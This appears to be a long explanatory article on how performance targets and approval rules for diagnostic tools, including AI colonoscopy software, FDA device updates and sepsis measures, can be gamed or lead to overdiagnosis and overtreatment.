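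The program's true specificity is almost certainly above 82.5%, because even the bottom of the 95% confidence interval is 88.3%. The interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below 85%. A program with a true sensitivity of 83% would score above 85% in roughly one trial of this size in five. The program would have needed to score about 90% to rule out a true sensitivity below 85%.

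The researchers let staff try up to three times to get usable images, then dilate the patient's pupils and try up to three more times. About 65% of people needed only one attempt, and 24% needed dilation. These repeats were not threshold-seeking, because the program checked image quality before it gave a diagnosis, and staff stopped when the photographs were clear enough, whether or not the program then found disease.

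The same reasoning applies to a change in recruitment during the trial. To enrol enough people with the disease, the researchers began seeking patients with poorly controlled blood sugar. The protocol allowed this, and the statistician who triggered the change did not know any of the program's results. About half of the 198 people with the disease in the final analysis joined this way. The researchers corrected specificity for the change but not sensitivity, because they had wanted to include more severe cases.

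Abràmoff and colleagues calculated a worst-case sensitivity of 80.7% by assuming that the program was wrong about all 40 people without a complete reference grading. This figure leaves out people whose photographs the program rejected. Counting the 10 of them who had the disease as missed cases too would lower sensitivity to about 77%, and a trial of this size could not then have ruled out a true value below 75%. The program is very unlikely to have been wrong about all 40 people, but a regulator that wants a firm pass should decide before the trial how to count people without a result.

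Changing the reference standard can move the result much further. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a study of a later version, IDx-DR 2.0, in patients with type 2 diabetes. The system's sensitivity was 91% when specialists graded the images on a European scale and 68% when they used an international one. A developer who could choose the scale after the test would get a second chance to pass without testing anyone again.

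### Small losses after approval

Once a device is on the market, its maker will want to update the software. No study can prove that two versions are exactly equal, so a regulator has to allow some margin of error. Suppose an update is allowed if its sensitivity is no more than 2 percentage points below the current version's. If five updates each lost 2 points, a device approved at 90% would end up at 80% without failing a test. Drug researchers call this gradual loss bio-creep.

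Feng and colleagues simulated the problem for medical AI. An update passed if it was better than the reference version on either sensitivity or specificity and no more than 5 percentage points worse on the other. The hypothetical manufacturer proposed updates that lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating which measure fell. When each update was compared only with the last approved version, about nine passed on average. Sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5%, and specificity from 78.7% to 71.9%.

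When the rule compared every update with the original version, both measures stayed near 78%. But this rule did badly in another simulation, in which the software first improved and then swung between better and worse. A version much worse than the current one could pass because it was no worse than the weak original. Sensitivity ended at 75%, compared with 80% under the rule that used the last approved version.

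Feng and colleagues therefore designed rules that compare each update with every version approved so far and limit the total risk of error across many tests. These rules worked well in both simulations but delayed good updates. When the manufacturer kept proposing large improvements, average sensitivity over the whole period was about 75% under the strictest rule, compared with 79% when the regulator approved every update.

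The stricter rules also assume that patients and medical practice stay much the same. When Feng and colleagues let the ranking of versions change over time, so that an update could look better one month and worse the next, the protection failed. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses how to control errors when the data shift. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic rule.

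In the United States, companies can agree updates with the FDA in advance through change control plans. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the agency reviews the plan when the company applies to sell the device. The company can then make the listed changes without a new application for each, as long as it tests them as the plan sets out. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that the guidance is not binding.

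This arrangement stops a company from making up a new test for each update, but it also means the FDA does not make a separate decision on each one. How well a plan guards against bio-creep depends on which earlier version each update has to match and whether the company tests the update on fresh data. Healthcare Dive reported that by late 2024 the agency had accepted such plans on all three of its main routes to market but had not authorised any adaptive AI device.

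### When a worthless product is worth submitting

Whether a company keeps trying depends on money as well as on the odds. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, consider a company that knows its drug does not work and has to decide whether to pay for a trial. It gains on average if

chance of a false pass × profit if approved > cost of the trial

In the paper's example, a trial costs $10 million and a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing. If approval is worth $100 million, the company earns back $5 million on average and loses the other $5 million, so it doesn't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it makes an average profit of $40 million. If companies have 20 useless drugs for every one that works, submit them all, and a working drug passes 80% of the time, 56% of the approved drugs will be useless. The regulator can deter companies from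 submitting useless drugs by cutting the chance of a false pass to 0.5%.

Retesting strengthens the incentive. If the company can run a new trial after each failure, the calculation is the same each time, so if the first trial was worth running, the next one is too. On average the company will need 20 trials, costing $200 million in total, and will still make $800 million. Software can cost far less to test. If running a new version on stored images costs $100,000 and gives a 5% chance of a false pass, another attempt is profitable on average for any product worth more than $2 million.

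The risk of a false pass therefore depends heavily on how a regulator combines the results of several tests. Bates and colleagues compare simplified versions of the FDA's rules for drugs, assuming the trials cost $50 million in total. If a drug has to succeed in two separate trials, each with a 2.5% chance of a false pass, a useless drug gets through about once in 1,600 attempts. Submitting it loses money on average even if approval is worth $10 billion. If success in either trial is enough, the chance rises to nearly 5%, and the same drug brings an expected profit of $444 million. Bates and colleagues say the FDA is normally stricter than the either-trial rule, but point to its approval of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one.

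The calculation leaves out lawsuits, recalls and damage to the company's reputation, all of which make bluffing less attractive. It also assumes the company knows its product is useless, but many developers believe theirs works. A strict rule can also keep good products out. If approval is worth only five times the cost of the trial, a false-pass rate of up to 20% would still deter bluffers, so a 5% rule would turn away useful drugs for little benefit.

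Bates and colleagues propose letting a company's reward grow with the evidence. They use a statistic called an e-value, which is never negative and averages at most 1 if the product is useless. If the regulator limits the company's profit to the cost of the trial multiplied by the e-value, a useless product cannot make money on average. The method also works when a company collects its data in stages. But it requires a regulator that can cap profits, and the FDA has no such role. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) describes later extensions of the model, for example to several companies at once.

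### When bunching came with fewer deaths

The four-hour target in English emergency departments shows why a cluster of results should not always be treated as fraud. According to *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, hospitals had to discharge, admit or transfer 98% of patients within four hours of arrival. The government later cut this to 95%. Managers who missed the target could lose their jobs, and some hospitals responded with the tricks described earlier.

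Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used the bunching of waiting times at the limit to estimate how the target changed care. They found that affected patients spent 21 minutes less in the department and that mortality fell by 14%. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them, and admission may have been a convenient way to end the measured wait. An auditor who saw only the bunching and the extra admissions might have concluded that hospitals were gaming the target, and would have missed the fall in mortality.

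The reason fewer patients died is less certain. In a 2019 version of the paper, Gruber and colleagues compared patients by how ill they were and hospitals by how crowded they were, and concluded that shorter waits were probably the reason, not the extra treatment. However, according to a column about the study on the economics website VoxEU, this part of the evidence is not causal.

The target may have worked because much of the hospitals' response was real. A hospital can falsify waiting times, but it can also meet the limit by seeing patients sooner, which may help them. A developer who retests an unchanged program until it passes does nothing for patients. The four-hour study leaves open how much the target harmed people outside the emergency department, including those whose operations hospitals cancelled to free staff.

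## Do detection targets lead diagnostic tools to find disease that needed no treatment?

A target can also reward a tool for finding more disease, which helps patients only if the extra disease would have harmed them. Finding a real abnormality that would never have harmed the patient is called overdiagnosis. It doesn't count as an error because the reference standard confirms the abnormality, so the tool's sensitivity goes up while the patient gets treatment and follow-up they did not need.

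Colonoscopy is a good place to look for this problem because doctors who perform it have worked to a detection target for more than twenty years, and researchers have tested AI assistance in dozens of randomised trials.

### How the adenoma detection rate became a target

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a thin tube with a camera through the bowel and removes polyps, small growths where most bowel cancers start. The target concerns one type of polyp, the adenoma, which can turn into cancer but usually doesn't. The adenoma detection rate is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma that a pathologist confirms by examining the tissue.

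*Key quality indicators in colonoscopy* (Rex, 2023) traces the adenoma detection rate to worries in the late 1990s about careless examinations. In a 1997 study of back-to-back colonoscopies, doctors missed 24% of adenomas, and individual doctors' miss rates ranged from 17% to 48%. In 2002 an American task force proposed the detection rate as a measure of quality, with a minimum of 20%. It set the minimum just below the average in screening studies to identify the weakest doctors without failing nearly everyone.

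The first evidence that a low detection rate led to more cancer came from Poland in 2010. Patients of doctors with rates below 20% were at least ten times as likely to develop bowel cancer after their colonoscopy as patients of doctors with higher rates. A larger study in 2014 found that each extra percentage point in a doctor's rate was associated with a 3% lower risk of later cancer and a 5% lower risk of dying from it.

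The minimum has since risen. *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition* (Jain, Javier and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy now recommends at least 35% overall, with 40% for men and 30% for women. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* gives the European minimum as 25%. These targets apply to doctors, not software, but they give a doctor who falls short a reason to use a tool that promises a higher rate.

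Counting later cancers would be a more direct measure, but they are too rare to judge one doctor by. If 34 in every 10,000 patients develop bowel cancer in the ten years after a colonoscopy, as one model estimates, a doctor with 500 patients would expect one or two cases. Chance could easily double that number or reduce it to zero.

Most of the evidence for the target compares different doctors. Doctors with high detection rates may also clean the bowel better and remove polyps more completely, and either habit could prevent cancer. Rex cites evidence that when doctors with low rates improved, their patients were better protected afterwards, which makes a causal link more likely. But training teaches doctors to examine the bowel more thoroughly, while software might raise the rate without changing how they examine it.

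### What AI assistance finds

Computer-aided detection software analyses the live video from the colonoscope and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, and the doctor decides whether to remove it. Soleymanjahi, Huebner and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Polyp Detection*, pooled 44 randomised trials with 36,201 cases. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of patients with the software and 36.7% without it, a relative increase of about 21%. The same relative increase would take a doctor from 30% to 36%, just past the American minimum.

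The gain was much smaller for advanced adenomas, the growths most likely to become cancer, which are at least 10 millimetres across or look more dangerous under the microscope. Colonoscopies found an average of 0.16 advanced adenomas with the software and 0.15 without. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.02, so the software might find anywhere from one fewer to two more per 100 colonoscopies.

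However, the share of patients with at least one advanced growth rose from 11.5% to 12.7%, and the interval for the increase excludes zero. Together, the trials suggest that for every 8 extra patients with an adenoma, about 1 extra patient had an advanced growth.

Doctors miss adenomas that the software can find. In six studies that measured missed adenomas, the software cut the share missed from 35% to 16% (Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025, *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*). But with the software, doctors in the 44 trials also removed almost two extra non-neoplastic (not precancerous) polyps per ten colonoscopies. These polyps do not count towards the target, because the pathologist rules them out, but only after the doctor has removed them.

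A more recent trial found less of this over-treatment. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, studied 1,356 people at four hospitals in Taiwan where doctors already had high detection rates. The rate of non-neoplastic removals was 4.6% with the software and 4.1% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

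The adenoma detection rate rose from 53.3% to 58.5%, an increase that narrowly missed statistical significance. Most of the extra adenomas were 5 millimetres or smaller. The number of these rose from 0.75 to 0.91 per colonoscopy, while the number of larger ones did not change significantly.

Doctors in all these trials knew when the software was on, which may have led some to look harder. A doctor who alternates between working with and without the software may also carry habits from one method to the other. The reviewers of the 44 trials suggest that future studies could randomize doctors instead of patients and measure later cancers, according to *AI-assisted colonoscopy does not improve detection of advanced neoplasias* (2024), a summary from the American College of Physicians.

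### From extra polyps to fewer cancers

Once a doctor has removed a polyp, nobody can know what it would have become. Overdiagnosis therefore cannot be identified in any one patient, and researchers have to estimate it by comparing the number of extra people found to have polyps with the number of cancers prevented. None of the 44 trials measured cancers or deaths, so estimates of the benefit come from a computer model.

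The model simulated 100,000 people aged 60 to 69 over ten years and assumed that everyone attended screening and follow-up. The table gives its results per 10,000 people, as Bretthauer and colleagues report them in a position statement for the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy.

| Outcome over ten years | Without AI | With AI | Difference (95% interval) | Certainty of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
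| Bowel cancers | 82 | 71 | 11 fewer (35 fewer to 17 more) | Very low |
| Deaths from bowel cancer | 15 | 13 | 2 fewer (10 fewer to 18 more) | Low |
| Cancers after colonoscopy | 34 | 23 | 11 fewer (22 fewer to 12 more) | Very low |
| People needing follow-up | 2,645 | 3,280 | 635 more (582 more to 688 more) | Low |

(The statement's running text swaps the two death figures and at one point gives 9 fewer cancers, but the figures in its table agree with each other.)

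The extra follow-up looks much more certain than the benefit. The low end of the interval for follow-up is still 582 more people, while the intervals for cancers and deaths include no effect. The model predicts almost no extra physical injury, with no more bowel perforations and about one more case of bleeding. The main burden on patients is more colonoscopies, along with the worry that follow-up can bring.

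If the central estimates are right, the software finds adenomas in about 800 more people out of 10,000 and prevents 11 cancers, or one cancer for every 73 additional people found to have an adenoma. Most of the other 72 were probably overdiagnosed, because very few small polyps ever become cancer, though some might have developed cancer after the ten years ended.

Even the estimate of 11 prevented cancers depends on the detection target being a good guide to later cancer risk. The model took the relationship between doctors' detection rates and later cancer from an observational study and applied it to detection with AI. It therefore assumes that finding extra adenomas with software protects patients as much as a higher detection rate did in that study. Halvorsen, Hassan and colleagues, who built the model, found in *Benefits, burden, and harms of computer aided polyp detection with artificial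 intelligence* (2025) that its estimates were sensitive to the assumed effects of screening on cancer risk and of the software on the detection rate.

The benefit also varies with why patients have a colonoscopy. In the United States, many people have one as their first screening test, but many European countries offer it only after a positive stool test. For people with a positive stool test, the model's estimate of ten-year cancer risk was 5.82% without AI and 5.77% with it, according to the trade publication HospiMedica's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Detects More Polyps but Has Modest Effect on Cancer Risk*. That is about 5 fewer cancers per 10,000 people, in a group with seven times the risk of people whose first screening test is a colonoscopy.

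Clinical experts who advised England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) doubted the model's central assumption. In NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026), they point out that the studies linking detection rates to cancer predate AI, and that doctors in those studies probably raised their rates through better technique, which shows them more of the bowel. Software can only mark what is already on the screen. One expert said that fewer than 0.1% of polyps under 5 millimetres develop into cancer.

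The experts' objection is persuasive, but it doesn't show that the benefit is zero. Some patients in the trials had advanced growths that doctors found only with the software's help, and a few tiny adenomas do become dangerous. The objection makes it likely that cancer risk falls by less than the detection rate suggests, but it doesn't establish how much less.

The amount of extra follow-up depends partly on the rules for deciding who needs it. In the Taiwanese trial, Hsu and colleagues applied two sets of guidelines to the same patients. Under the American rules, the software raised the share of people due back in three to five years from 7.2% to 10.4%. Under the European rules, the share due back in three years was almost the same with the software (18.4%) as without it (17.9%). Changing how doctors respond to tiny adenomas could therefore avoid some of the extra follow-up, even if the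 software keeps finding them.

### Three panels, three answers

Three expert panels have reached different conclusions from largely the same evidence. *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025), a guideline in *The BMJ*, suggests that doctors should not use the software routinely. The European society published a statement in favour of it on the same day in March 2025. In *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy*, the American Gastroenterological Association recommends neither for nor against the software because the evidence on cancer and deaths is too uncertain, although its panel accepts the higher detection rate as an important surrogate.

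The recommendations from the BMJ's international panel and the European society are both weak, meaning that the panels expect well-informed patients to differ. The European panel used evidence tables supplied by the BMJ panel and chose between two prepared texts. Its members voted 13 to 6 for the text that favoured the software, which gave more weight to the chance of avoiding cancer and death. The rejected text opposed the software and gave more weight to avoiding extra colonoscopies, anxiety and overdiagnosis.

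The model's central estimates are 635 extra people in follow-up and 11 fewer cancers, or about 58 people per cancer prevented. Many patients would probably accept that. But if AI prevents only half as many cancers as the model suggests, the figure rises to about 115, and if it prevents none, the extra follow-up has no benefit. Two people who weigh cancer against colonoscopies in the same way could therefore still disagree, because one is more willing to act on an uncertain benefit.

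Both panels also had to guess what "most well-informed patients" would choose, because nobody had asked them. Foroutan and colleagues found that patients value lower mortality and worry about anxiety, overdiagnosis and frequent check-ups, but according to Bretthauer and colleagues, the BMJ panel found no relevant studies of preferences about this software. A survey that gave patients the figures in the table, with their uncertainty, could settle part of the dispute more quickly than another detection trial.

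The panels' membership may also have influenced their recommendations. The BMJ panel had three patient partners, 11 healthcare providers and seven research methodologists, while the European society chose 23 of its own members with expertise in colonoscopy. Specialists who have spent years trying to find more polyps might favour a tool that does so, although nearly a third of the society's votes went against it, and the society barred members with financial links to the software's makers from voting.

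The two recommendations also differ in scope. The BMJ guideline covers everyone who has a colonoscopy, including people with symptoms, while the European recommendation applies only to screening and to follow-up of earlier polyps.

### Can doctors game the detection rate?

A doctor can meet the target without examining patients any better. The adenoma detection rate counts patients with at least one adenoma, so finding a second or third in the same patient doesn't raise it. A doctor who finds one early could hurry through the rest of the bowel, a habit known as "one and done". If two doctors each find adenomas in 35 of 100 patients, both have a rate of 35%, even if one finds 35 adenomas in total and the other finds 60.

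Rex argues that the adenoma detection rate is hard to game because it covers the whole bowel and pathologists are consistent in deciding whether a polyp is an adenoma. It is therefore harder to inflate than the polyp detection rate, which a doctor can raise by removing harmless growths. In a very large literature, he knows of only one clear instance of "one and done", where doctors search less carefully after finding one adenoma. The doctors in that case did not know that anyone was measuring their rates, and he suspects they were responding to American payment rules, under which doctors are generally paid only for the first polyp they remove.

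That is good evidence against widespread cheating, though not conclusive. The detection rate cannot reveal "one and done", so only researchers who count every adenoma are likely to find it. Jain and colleagues cite a comparison of academic and community practices in which detection rates differed by only 10%, but a measure that also reflects the number of adenomas differed by 25%. Doctors who stopped looking after the first adenoma would produce this pattern, but so would differences in skill or in the patients.

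Another method, "indication gaming", changes which patients count. In 2006 American guidelines began to base the rate on first-time screening colonoscopies alone, leaving out examinations to investigate symptoms. Some patients qualified for both kinds of examination. Aloysius, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Overall Polyp Detection Rate as a Surrogate Measure for Screening Efficacy*, explain that a doctor could wait for the result and record the examination as non-screening if there was no adenoma. Suppose a doctor found adenomas in 22 of 100 such patients and recorded 15 of the examinations without adenomas as non-screening. The rate would rise to 22 out of 85, or 25.9%, enough to meet the 25% minimum that American guidelines set in 2015.

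The 2024 American guidelines, which set the 35% minimum, count examinations for screening, follow-up and symptoms together, so a doctor no longer gains by relabelling one as another. The wider count may change the average very little. Aloysius and colleagues analysed nearly 299,000 colonoscopies in an American database and found that the median doctor detected polyps in 25.5% of screening patients and 24.0% of all patients. But Rex recommends excluding patients with positive stool tests from the rate, because they have adenomas so often that a clinic could meet the minimum simply by seeing more of them.

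Counting more types of examination can change who appears to benefit from AI. *Availability and use of computer-aided detection during colonoscopy* (Rao, Wanigaratne and colleagues, 2026), a small study from Melbourne, compared seven endoscopists before and after their hospital introduced the software. The four who used it in most but not all of their procedures raised their combined detection rate from 29% to 41.9%, crossing the American pass mark. When examinations to investigate symptoms were excluded, their rate rose only from 47% to 50%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

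The rate in examinations for symptoms, calculated by subtraction, rose from about 20% to 36%. These four doctors would therefore pass comfortably with the software if every examination counted, but would show little change if examinations for symptoms were excluded. Nothing in the study suggests that anyone chose the definition for this reason. The study included only 105 of the group's procedures after the software arrived, the patients before and after differed in age, and nurses estimated from memory how often each doctor used the software.

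In the same study, two other doctors used the software every time. Their detection rate fell from 64.2% to 58.1%, but the number of adenomas they found per patient more than doubled, from 0.90 to 2.08. The official target is based on the detection rate, so it would not have reflected this increase, whatever its cause.

The target also leaves out serrated lesions, a different type of growth that is flat, hard to see and responsible for perhaps 20% to 30% of bowel cancers. Rex says a small fraction of doctors have high adenoma rates but find few serrated lesions, and that their patients have a higher risk of later cancer. It is unclear how much AI helps doctors find these lesions. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* describes two analyses of 48 trials each. One found better detection of the main type of serrated lesion with two products, and the other found no significant improvement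 with any product.

### Does passing with AI count as gaming?

A doctor who turns on the software to meet the target could be gaming it without cheating. A pathologist confirms the adenomas, and the doctor may sincerely believe that finding more of them saves lives. It would still be gaming if cancers fell by less than the higher detection rate implies. If each percentage-point increase in the rate means 3% fewer cancers after colonoscopy, an 8-point increase implies about 22% fewer. The real reduction could be much smaller if most of the extra adenomas are tiny.

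The same rate could then mean different things for different doctors. A doctor who reaches 36% through careful examination may protect patients better than one who reaches it with the software but would be at 30% without it. The task force created the target to identify doctors who examine the bowel poorly, and the software could hide some of them. There is no direct evidence of this yet, or of how many doctors adopted AI because of the target.

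Relying on the software could also weaken doctors' own skills. NICE heard of studies abroad in which doctors' detection rates, after they stopped using AI, were lower than before they had started using it. Its committee drew no strong conclusion, because changes in the mix of patients could also explain the fall.

### Waiting for the cancer results

In March 2026 NICE allowed English hospitals to use six of these tools for four years while the companies collect more evidence. NICE's economic model used the detection rate as a stand-in for sensitivity, so uncertainty about the target also made the estimate of value for money uncertain. Each tool had roughly a 50% chance of being cost-effective at NICE's usual limits. The committee noted that the model left out some of the cost of following up people with small polyps.

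The committee most wants data on cancers after colonoscopy. NICE's draft *Evidence generation plan* (2025) covered five of the tools and listed "No evidence" on this outcome for all five. NICE listed one ongoing study of cancer rates after AI-assisted detection, for the product ENDO-AID.

A firm answer will need a much larger trial. By a standard calculation, researchers would have to follow about 37,000 people in each group for ten years to have an 80% chance of confirming the model's predicted fall from 34 to 23 cancers per 10,000. The two groups together would include about twice as many people as all 44 detection trials combined. If the true benefit is half as large, the trial would need more than four times as many people.

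## What happens when missed cases are counted and needless treatment is not?

The extra polyps that colonoscopy software finds are at least real. A target can also lead doctors to treat people who don't have the disease, if it counts every patient who misses prompt treatment but doesn't count patients treated needlessly. American hospitals had a target like this for pneumonia in the 2000s. It didn't involve AI, but it is the best-studied example of how such a target affects care.

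### The four-hour pneumonia rule

The measure was the share of pneumonia patients who received antibiotics within four hours of arrival. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, used it as a quality standard, and from 2004 the public could compare hospitals' scores. The evidence for it came from the records of patients whose final diagnosis was pneumonia. An emergency doctor doesn't yet know the final diagnosis, and in the first few hours heart failure or a blood clot in the lung can look much like pneumonia.

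Suppose 100 people arrive coughing and short of breath, and 60 of them have pneumonia. After four hours, the doctors are sure of the diagnosis for 45 of those 60. The hospital scores 75% if they treat only those 45, and 100% if they give antibiotics to all 100 people. The 40 people without pneumonia then get drugs that probably won't help them, but this doesn't lower the hospital's score, because the measure covers only patients whose final diagnosis is pneumonia.

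Kanwar, Brar and colleagues found something like this at one hospital, which they studied before and after the limit fell from eight hours to four (*Misdiagnosis of community-acquired pneumonia and inappropriate utilization of antibiotics*). The share of patients in the study whose final diagnosis was pneumonia fell from 75.9% in 2003 to 58.9% in 2005. Antibiotic use per patient rose by about a fifth, while mortality did not change significantly. In another study, reported by American Medical News (2008), doctors were 39% more likely to wrongly diagnose pneumonia under the pressure of public reporting. The article also said that researchers had linked the measure to a severe outbreak at a small rural hospital of *Clostridium difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can bring on.

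National figures suggest a smaller effect. If every hospital had changed as much as the one Kanwar and colleagues studied, doctors would have made about 29% more pneumonia diagnoses for the same number of true cases. In a national sample of 13,042 emergency visits by adults with respiratory symptoms, the share with a pneumonia diagnosis would then have risen from 10% to nearly 13%. It was 11% after public reporting began, too close to 10% to count as a change. Perhaps only some hospitals reacted strongly. Doctors also misdiagnose pneumonia when they have no deadline to meet. *Inappropriate Diagnosis of Pneumonia Among Hospitalized Adults* found that 12% of 17,290 patients treated for it in 48 Michigan hospitals did not meet the standard for the diagnosis.

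The critics' objection led to changes anyway. According to *Public Reporting of Antibiotic Timing in Patients with Pneumonia* (2008), the limit was raised to six hours because the old one had put pressure on doctors to treat patients before they knew what was wrong. Regulators later retired the measure. One of that paper's authors wrote on the Society of Hospital Medicine's blog that the measure had failed, and that under it thousands of patients received antibiotics for heart failure, lung clots and other illnesses that were not infections. The post suggests counting any score between 80% and 100% as good for some measures. In the example above, doctors could then wait for a clearer diagnosis in 12 of the 60 pneumonia patients without lowering the hospital's standing, so they would have less reason to treat all 100.

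### SEP-1 and the dispute over antibiotics

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and delayed treatment can be fatal. In October 2015 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main American public health insurance programmes, began requiring hospitals to report how often they followed a set of steps called SEP-1. Within three hours, staff must measure lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen), take blood cultures and give broad-spectrum antibiotics (which act against many kinds of bacteria). Some patients must also receive a large volume of fluid. A hospital gets credit for a patient only if staff complete every required step.

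Doctors worried about the parallel with pneumonia from the start. The Infectious Diseases Society of America and three other medical societies wrote to CMS about the possible effect on antibiotic use, in a letter included in the Society of Hospital Medicine's *SHM Signs on to Letter Addressing Sepsis Measure Concerns*. By some estimates, up to 40% of patients first treated for sepsis probably have no bacterial infection, and few of those who do have one need the strongest drugs. *Trends in Empiric Broad-Spectrum Antibiotic Use for Suspected Community-Onset Sepsis*, which covered 241 American hospitals from 2017 to 2021, found resistant bacteria in only 9.5% of the suspected cases that doctors treated with broad-spectrum antibiotics. The other 90.5% of prescriptions weren't necessarily mistakes, because many of those patients needed some antibiotic and doctors had to choose one before lab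 results showed which.

None of this shows that SEP-1 caused the overuse. In *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management*, Rhee, Yu and colleagues (2021) tested whether it did, using data on 117,510 patients with suspected sepsis in 114 hospitals. The share who received drugs against *Pseudomonas*, a hard-to-treat bacterium, rose from 27.7% to 40.4% between late 2013 and late 2017. But the rise had begun before SEP-1, and they found no significant jump or change in pace when the measure took effect. Lactate testing did increase immediately. The combined rate of death or discharge to hospice stayed at about 20%.

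The antibiotic result is uncertain. For the *Pseudomonas* drugs, the 95% interval for an immediate change runs from a 17% fall in the odds of treatment to more than a doubling, so SEP-1 could have had a sizeable effect that the study missed. Rhee and colleagues point to other studies that found an increase. In one group of 111 hospitals, use of drugs kept mainly for resistant and hospital-acquired infections had been falling by about 0.5% a month. It rose by 2.3% when SEP-1 began and then almost stopped falling, which left it about 11% above the old trend after 21 months. But *C. difficile* infections in the same hospitals fell by 7.3% when SEP-1 began, although critics had feared they would rise.

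Defenders of such bundles put more weight on survival. *Assessment of implementation methods in sepsis* cites many observational studies in which more patients survived after hospitals adopted a bundle, and others in which hospitals that followed the steps more closely had fewer deaths. After New York State made sepsis protocols compulsory, mortality fell by more than in similar states without such rules. If SEP-1 saves lives, that may justify giving some patients antibiotics they don't need.

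Rhee and colleagues reply that a bundle usually comes with a campaign to recognise sepsis earlier, which changes who is counted as having sepsis. Suppose a hospital records 100 cases and 25 deaths, then looks harder and adds 50 milder cases with 3 deaths. Mortality falls from 25% to under 19%, though the same people die as before. To avoid this problem, Rhee and colleagues identified patients by fixed signs such as blood pressure and temperature, not by the diagnosis that doctors wrote down. They also counted discharges to hospice. After SEP-1, deaths in hospital fell from 14.0% to 13.2% of patients, but discharges to hospice rose from 6.3% to 7.2%, so hospitals judged on in-hospital deaths alone would have appeared to improve.

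Rhee and colleagues' method answers the objection about milder cases, but they acknowledge that it doesn't settle whether the steps help an individual patient. Their data end in 2017, before hospitals' SEP-1 scores became public. New York's programme went further than SEP-1 by including staff education and public reporting of outcomes, and it may have worked where a reporting duty alone did not. The case for treating quickly is stronger for septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, than for milder sepsis, though Rhee and colleagues found no fall in mortality among patients with suspected shock either.

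There is good evidence that SEP-1 changed lactate testing, mixed evidence that it changed antibiotic treatment, and weak evidence that it changed survival. Several medical societies have since asked CMS to drop SEP-1 and measure patients' outcomes instead. A later position paper led by the infectious disease society advises hospitals to monitor unnecessary broad-spectrum antibiotics as well as undertreatment, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' summary, *IDSA-Led Position Paper Calls for New Guidelines for Improving Sepsis Outcomes*.

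### Sepsis alerts that come after the doctor has acted

A three-hour deadline gives hospitals a reason to want software that detects sepsis early. A typical program recalculates each patient's risk throughout the stay, using vital signs, laboratory results and other records, and alerts staff when the risk crosses a cutoff. The program can have high sensitivity and still give doctors little useful information, because a correct alert can come too late.

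Suppose 100 patients develop sepsis and the program flags 80 of them at some point, for a sensitivity of 80%. For 55 of those 80, a doctor had ordered blood cultures or antibiotics before the alert, so only the other 25 could have benefited from it. If the program uses test orders and prescriptions as inputs, the doctor's orders may even have triggered the alert.

A fairer test excludes every prediction the program made after clinicians first acted. Kamran and colleagues (2024) did this and found that accuracy dropped. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software, had already faced criticism in 2021, when outside researchers found that its sepsis model missed most patients with sepsis and still raised many false alarms. Epic has since released newer versions, so that result applies to the old model.

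Alerts can also change the cases that researchers use to judge them. Many definitions of sepsis depend partly on what doctors do. Rhee and colleagues, for instance, counted a patient as a suspected case only if someone had ordered a blood culture. A patient with heart failure may have a fast pulse, rapid breathing and poor kidney function without having sepsis. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture, the patient now fits the definition, and the false alarm goes into the records as a success. A hospital can prevent this by hiding the program's alerts from staff for a while and comparing them with what the doctors found on their own.

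Rhee and colleagues cite studies in which computerised alerts quickly increased lactate testing, including one that found no improvement in hospital mortality. These studies show that alerts change what staff do, but they don't establish whether alerts lead to needless treatment, and an extra blood test is a much smaller burden than a course of antibiotics.

### Eye injections and negative predictive value

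In neovascular age-related macular degeneration, abnormal blood vessels damage the centre of the retina and can cause loss of central vision. Patients receive injections into the eye, usually every 4 to 16 weeks. Under the common "treat and extend" approach, clinicians compare each new retinal scan with the last. They add two weeks to the gap before the next injection if the disease looks stable, and shorten the gap if it looks active.

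*Safety and efficacy of an artificial intelligence-enabled decision tool for treatment decisions* (Hogg, Brittain and colleagues, 2023) is a protocol for testing whether software could make that judgement. The software measures fluid and tissue in both scans, and a simple rule converts the change into a result of "active" or "stable". An independent reading centre at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London provides the reference standard. The study used scans from past visits, so it could not affect anyone's treatment.

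The main measure was relative negative predictive value, which is the share of the software's "stable" verdicts that are right, divided by the same share for clinicians. The software would pass if the 95% confidence interval for that ratio lay entirely above 0.90. Hogg and colleagues explain that the patients and carers they consulted worried most about losing sight through too little treatment. Extra injections slightly raise the risk of complications and cost the health service money, but they seemed less bad than too little treatment. Badal, Lee and Esserman (2023), in *Guiding principles for the responsible development of artificial intelligence tools for healthcare*, observe that medicine often makes this choice and accepts overtreatment in order to find every case. They want developers to work out the burden of each overdiagnosis on the patient and the health system before they build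 a tool.

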